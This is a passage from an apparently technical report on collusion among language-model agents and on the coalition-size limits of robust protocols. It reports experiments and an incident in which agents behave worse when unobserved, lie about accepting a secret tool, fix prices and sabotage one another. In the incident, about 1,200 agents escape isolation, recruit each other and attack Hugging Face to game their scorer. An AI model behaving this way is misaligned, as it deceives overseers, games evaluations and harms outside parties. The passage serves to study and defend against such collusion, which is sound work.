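For these four models, Zeng and Rudzicz also varied whether the prompt said that an outside evaluator could see the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hints 36% of the time if the evaluator could see it and 68% if it couldn't, as one would expect from an agent that weighs the risk of detection. Sonnet 5 refused whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that couldn't see the decision.

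The researchers then asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. The agents denied it in 72 of 456 cases, almost always when the observer could see only the agent's report, not the record. A 10-point penalty for proven acceptance had no consistent effect on these denials. Leniency schemes that rely on agents' confessions would therefore need records to check them against.

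### Learning agents and unused threats

A model that assumes agents maximise their payoffs best predicts where they end up after repeated rewards. It is worse at predicting when they start colluding, whether they stop, and how they respond to a description of an opportunity they haven't tried. The agents in these experiments behave more like learners that start from their instructions and adjust to feedback.

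That is a problem for punishments meant to deter agents without ever being used, such as the wills in the asynchronous protocols. A rational agent works out the consequences in advance and doesn't stall, but a learning agent may have to experience the punishment before it stops stalling, and each punishment also harms the honest agents. An operator could let agents experience the penalties in trial runs before real work begins, with fines large enough to stand out from ordinary variation in rewards.

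Memory makes collusion harder to manage. Wiping the agents' memories to end collusion also erases any memory of fines, but if the operator keeps the memories, the habit of colluding may outlast the rewards that produced it. Regular wiping could still work on a queue whose workers start out honest, but the intervals would have to be short, because fresh DeepSeek pairs began colluding within four episodes when rewards were in place.

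The operator can also retrain the agents instead of changing the payoffs. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games. A verdict backed by the complete log earned 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Without the log, a rejection earned 0 and an acceptance −1, even if the partner's work was fine. In ten new sequences, the model colluded in 1% of episodes, compared with 65% before training, and did about as well on its own tasks as before.

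During these tests, the trained agents still saw the original rewards, under which 86% of their rejections without the log counted as wrong. They also resisted an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% for untrained agents. In the theory's terms, training turned rational agents into mostly honest ones. The training holds up when the rule is reworded, but Luo and colleagues tested it only in this game, and it requires an evidence check that agents can't tamper with.

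### Counting agents that ignore incentives

An agent that keeps colluding when it gains nothing is malicious in the theory's sense, so the cautious choice is to count it under *t*, not *k*.

The intended behaviour must then be immune to more agents, and some games fail that test with even one. Protocols that rely on incentives also need more agents in total:

| Protocol | Two rational, one malicious | Three malicious |
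| --- | --- | --- |
| Asynchronous, exact, without punishment | 13 | 13 |
| Asynchronous, exact, with punishment | 11 | 13 |
| TRAP | 7 | 10 |

Treating these agents as malicious is safe but probably too pessimistic, because the colluders in Cahyono's game had one predictable fault. In a smaller set of tests with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked colluding agents whether the complete log had arrived, and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they said no. The agents did not cover for their partner in any of their 60 answers. They also accepted only 2 of 27 faulty results when the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour.

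A specific safeguard may therefore take far fewer resources than adding agents. On the queue, ordinary software could count an accepting vote only after the checker has received the test log. This wouldn't ensure that the checker reads the log, but it would remove the shortcut these agents learned. The operator should still use *t* for agents whose faults it can't describe this precisely.

Counting colluding agents under *t* also works only if a limited number of agents collude. In Luo and colleagues' runs, all ten pairs of the untrained model settled into collusion. If every worker runs such a model and gets similar feedback, *t* may have to include all of them, and no protocol tolerates that.

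A refusal to collude doesn't show that an agent is honest, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed a test that used the standard offer and failed one that used the neutral description.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments tests a (*k*,*t*)-robust protocol. Honest behaviour isn't an equilibrium in the verification game, so its failure there isn't evidence against protocols in which it is an equilibrium. The groups are also too small to study most of the thresholds, since tolerating even one deviator requires five agents in the exact asynchronous case.

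The experiments also don't test asynchronous timing. The agents take turns or move together in fixed rounds, and every message arrives before the next step, so no agent can pass off a refusal to answer as a slow connection or wait to see how others voted. Finally, agents might respond differently to consequences that affect their later training or access to tools than to points described in a prompt.

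The verification game could be adapted to test the incentive assumption more directly. If partners are right 87% of the time, honesty becomes the better choice once the fine for each unsupported acceptance exceeds 7.4 points. Researchers could compare fines of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 points, with and without an explanation, in fresh pairs and in pairs that already collude. If agents calculate which choice is better, collusion should drop sharply between fines of 5 and 10 points. If they learn from feedback, it should fall more gradually, and faster with larger fines. If they act mainly from habit, the pairs that already collude should hardly respond.

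A test of an actual protocol would need at least five agents, random message delays and ordinary code to handle the cryptography. The models would decide only whether to run that code, stall or coordinate a deviation. The test would compare two versions of the protocol, one in which the punishment outweighs the gain from stalling and one in which it doesn't, to see whether the threat itself changes what the agents do.

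## When the bound on coalition size fails

Every guarantee in the earlier sections requires that at most *k* agents collude and at most *t* misbehave in other ways. A protocol can't check whether these limits hold, because a colluder that follows the rules until its partners are ready looks honest. The operator has to justify the limits from what it knows about the agents. It can't rely much on large coalitions being hard to coordinate, because one owner can run a thousand software agents, and copies of a model may act alike without any coordination.

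### Accounts and the parties behind them

The 13 purchasing agents that held an auction without an auctioneer can tolerate up to three deviators. If one firm secretly controls four of the 13 accounts, it exceeds that limit without persuading anyone. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*. Reid and colleagues describe it as a single agent posing as many distinct counterparties, and warn that it can undermine any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. In their example, an agent uses three of its identities to report good experiences with a fourth, giving the fourth an unearned reputation.

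*On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) distinguishes *principals*, the real parties, from *identities*, the names visible to a mechanism. Each identity belongs to one principal, and it is a Sybil if that principal also controls another. In these terms, *k* + *t* must be at least the total number of identities that misbehaving principals control.

False identities increase *n* as well as *f*, but an attacker who creates enough of them can still violate the bound. With *h* honest agents and *f* false ones, *n* is *h* + *f*, so the condition *n* > 4*f* becomes *h* > 3*f*. An attacker needs four false identities to violate it when there are 12 honest agents, and 400 when there are 1,200.

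Identity checks make those accounts harder to get. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity, which adds a real-world cost to each identity and gives the operator someone to hold responsible. A firm could still register many agents, but the operator would know they belonged together and could give each firm one vote. The one-vote rule fails if the firm sets up shell companies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists a swarm of individually valid identities as a threat, so checking credentials one at a time is not enough. It also lists an owner replacing an agent's model after registration, which would make a register of who runs which model unreliable.

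Another defence is to give new identities very little influence. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain, each identity starts with a minimal weight. It can gain more only after a waiting period, and only if independent reviewers rate its work well or established agents trust it. The rule limits the influence of each new identity but not an attacker's total, so if a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of an established worker's, 1,000 new identities have the influence of ten established workers. *Deliberative Curation* calls the waiting period a weak barrier to patient attackers, who can create thousands of agents at almost no cost.

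High barriers to entry also make collusion easier, Idowu and colleagues note, because a small circle of insiders can dominate. Their example is the French mobile market, where three operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth entered in 2012 and forced them to launch cheaper brands. Similarly, a queue that makes newcomers wait is safer from fake workers, but it also protects established workers who trade votes.

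The operator can instead look for identities that support one another suspiciously often. *Fortytwo* (2025) describes a system in which AI models rank one another's answers. For each pair, the system records how often one model puts the other's answer in the top half, and it gives that support less weight if the rate is well above what random ranking would produce. This can catch a small group whose members always vote for one another. But it can also discount honest reviewers who keep ranking a good worker highly, and an attacker with many identities can spread its votes so that no pair stands out.

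### Copies that make the same choice

An operator that owns the whole queue knows how many workers it has created, so Sybils are less of a problem. But those workers often run the same model, in which case their failures are not independent.

Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of misbehaving. A group of 13 can tolerate three deviators, and if the agents misbehave independently, this bound fails about 0.3% of the time. A group of 25 can tolerate six, and the bound fails about 0.02% of the time. But if the agents are copies that all misbehave together, the bound fails 5% of the time, however many copies the operator adds.

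Real copies fall between these extremes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents with the same model, surrounding software and context often act alike even when they have many options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents shared a job system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Without needing to agree on it, they flooded the system with programs that requested a place 30 times a second, which left them all worse off. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs.

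Anthropic also tested whether similar agents would compete on price. It placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers choose prices and buyers respond to them. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

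The agreements on minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because sellers with identical costs may also charge the same price when they compete. The key evidence would be how far prices were above the competitive level, but Anthropic gives neither price levels nor the number of runs. It may well be right to call the matching prices collusion, but confirming that would require these details.

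Copies don't always cooperate, though. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up on their own instructions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all defected at the same time, which lowered their scores.

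Whether copies form a coalition depends on their goals and circumstances as well as on the model. Checkers on a queue have the same instructions, tools and rewards, so an operator should assume that whatever leads one to accept bad work could affect them all. Closing private channels limits deals between particular workers but doesn't reduce this shared risk.

### Whether mixing models reduces collusion

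If copies are the problem, using different models seems an obvious solution. Experiments on pricing suggest that it depends on how the agents differ.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, set prices repeatedly. They made some agents less patient by giving them a shorter time horizon in the prompt, and reduced some agents' access to competitors' past prices. They also paired language models with Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation.

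| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one adaptive Q-learner | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit cartel theory, in which members must value future profits and be able to detect cheating. A difference in model size changes neither condition. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so the difference in size seems to have helped them coordinate.

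In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested markets in which four firms set prices for 200 periods without communicating. Each firm used a low-cost model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each: four with the same model at every firm, six with two firms on each of two models, and one with all four models.

In this market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is 2.05. At the monopoly price each firm earns 0.20 per period, but a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs earns 0.34. Lee measured collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the firms captured. This share was 79% when all four firms ran Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms running GPT captured none of the gap, because their prices drifted above the monopoly price.

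Overall, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model markets. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion because Gemini opened with high prices, while adding Claude tended to reduce it. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. There is only one such combination, so the result can't show whether diversity itself or this particular set of models made the difference. As Lee notes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also found about as much market division between models from different companies as between copies of the same model.

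Lee used each company's cheapest model at its minimum reasoning setting, so stronger models may behave differently. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that agents from four companies will act independently. Giving agents different objectives and information looks more useful than varying their brand or size, at least against tacit collusion over prices.

The mix also affects whom a penalty should target. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which set slightly lower prices. A fine on the firm that raises the price would leave most of the gain with the firms that follow it.

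### How 1,200 agents found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI.

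Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. The agents wanted to fool the program that scored their work, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They were wrong about what the program checked, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Removing the real gain from collusion would not have deterred them, because they mistakenly expected to gain from it.

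With *n* = 1,200, the condition *n* > 4(*k* + *t*) allows at most 299 deviators, fewer than half the number that joined the attack. Tolerating 700 would require at least 2,801 agents. The incident shows how large a coalition can be, but it does not show that a theorem failed, because the agents were not running such a protocol.

It also doesn't show that 700 out of every 1,200 agents would collude. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so the 1,200 were not a random sample. A protocol with just 20,000 of the agents that OpenAI launched could have tolerated 4,999 deviators, more than the 1,200 on the board. But a small protocol whose members all came from the board might have had hardly any honest agents.

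The theorems already allow colluders to talk freely, so a hidden board doesn't violate their assumptions. But it undermines the choice of a small *k* if the operator chose it because the agents couldn't reach one another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives another such case, citing a UK AI Security Institute report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

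The coalition also grew by recruiting. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another. When one agent hesitated because the target was outside its task, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In the theory, honest agents stay honest whatever messages they receive. If messages can turn them into colluders, a limit on coalition size that holds at the start of a task may not hold by the end.

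Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left. Plain *k*-resilience doesn't rule out coalitions in which some members lose, so this behavior is a practical reason to prefer strong *k*-resilience.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also shared a message board and often had the same kind of impossible task, so we can't tell from the incident how much each factor contributed. The details are also less certain than the precise figures make them seem, because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. METR warns that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about.

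### Making the bound more credible

A guarantee with a stated limit still helps the operator decide what to secure. For each owner, model, shared document or message board, the operator can estimate how many agents it could corrupt at once. If that number is more than *k* + *t*, the guarantee depends on that one thing not failing.

Under the condition *n* > 4(*k* + *t*), the system can survive the failure of any one model only if no model runs more than *k* + *t* of the agents. The operator therefore needs at least five models, however many agents there are. Four are enough if the operator accepts a small error and can use *n* > 3(*k* + *t*). The same minimums apply to owners.

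Using several models instead of one may reduce the risk only modestly. Suppose 13 agents run five models in groups of three, three, three, two and two, and each model has an independent 5% chance of failing in a way that makes all its agents misbehave. The number of deviators exceeds the limit of three only if at least two models fail, which happens about 2.3% of the time, compared with 5% if all the agents run the same model. The chance that at least one model fails rises to 23%, so the operator also has more failures to deal with. If the models share a weakness, the improvement is smaller still.

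Separate ownership should also help, because different owners are likely to give their agents different objectives and data, and such differences weakened collusion in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. Each owner also risks its own money. However, nobody seems to have tested directly whether separate ownership reduces collusion among language-model agents, and firms in the same market may want their agents to collude. Owners who buy the same service may also end up sharing data through it. Keppo and colleagues point to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which targeted information-sharing as a way for competitors to coordinate.

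Small groups make it practical to investigate every owner and model, and they limit the damage one coalition can do. But a small group is more likely to exceed its limit by chance. If 10% of 1,200 agents misbehave independently, a single group of all 1,200 has about 120 deviators, well within its limit of 299. If the operator divides the agents at random into groups of 13, about 3.4% of the groups will contain more than three deviators. Small groups also make tacit collusion easier in some markets, as the fall from 36% with three sellers to 3% with five suggests. They are therefore most useful when the operator can vet the members and assigns them to groups itself, so that colluders can't choose to join the same group.

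The operator also needs a way to tell when the limit no longer holds. Anderson recommends that monitors run a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family, since whatever misleads the agents could otherwise mislead the monitor too. On the queue, another copy of the workers' model would be a poor auditor of their votes. If the audit finds more suspects than the protocol tolerates, the operator should stop releasing results based on those votes until someone has checked the work independently.
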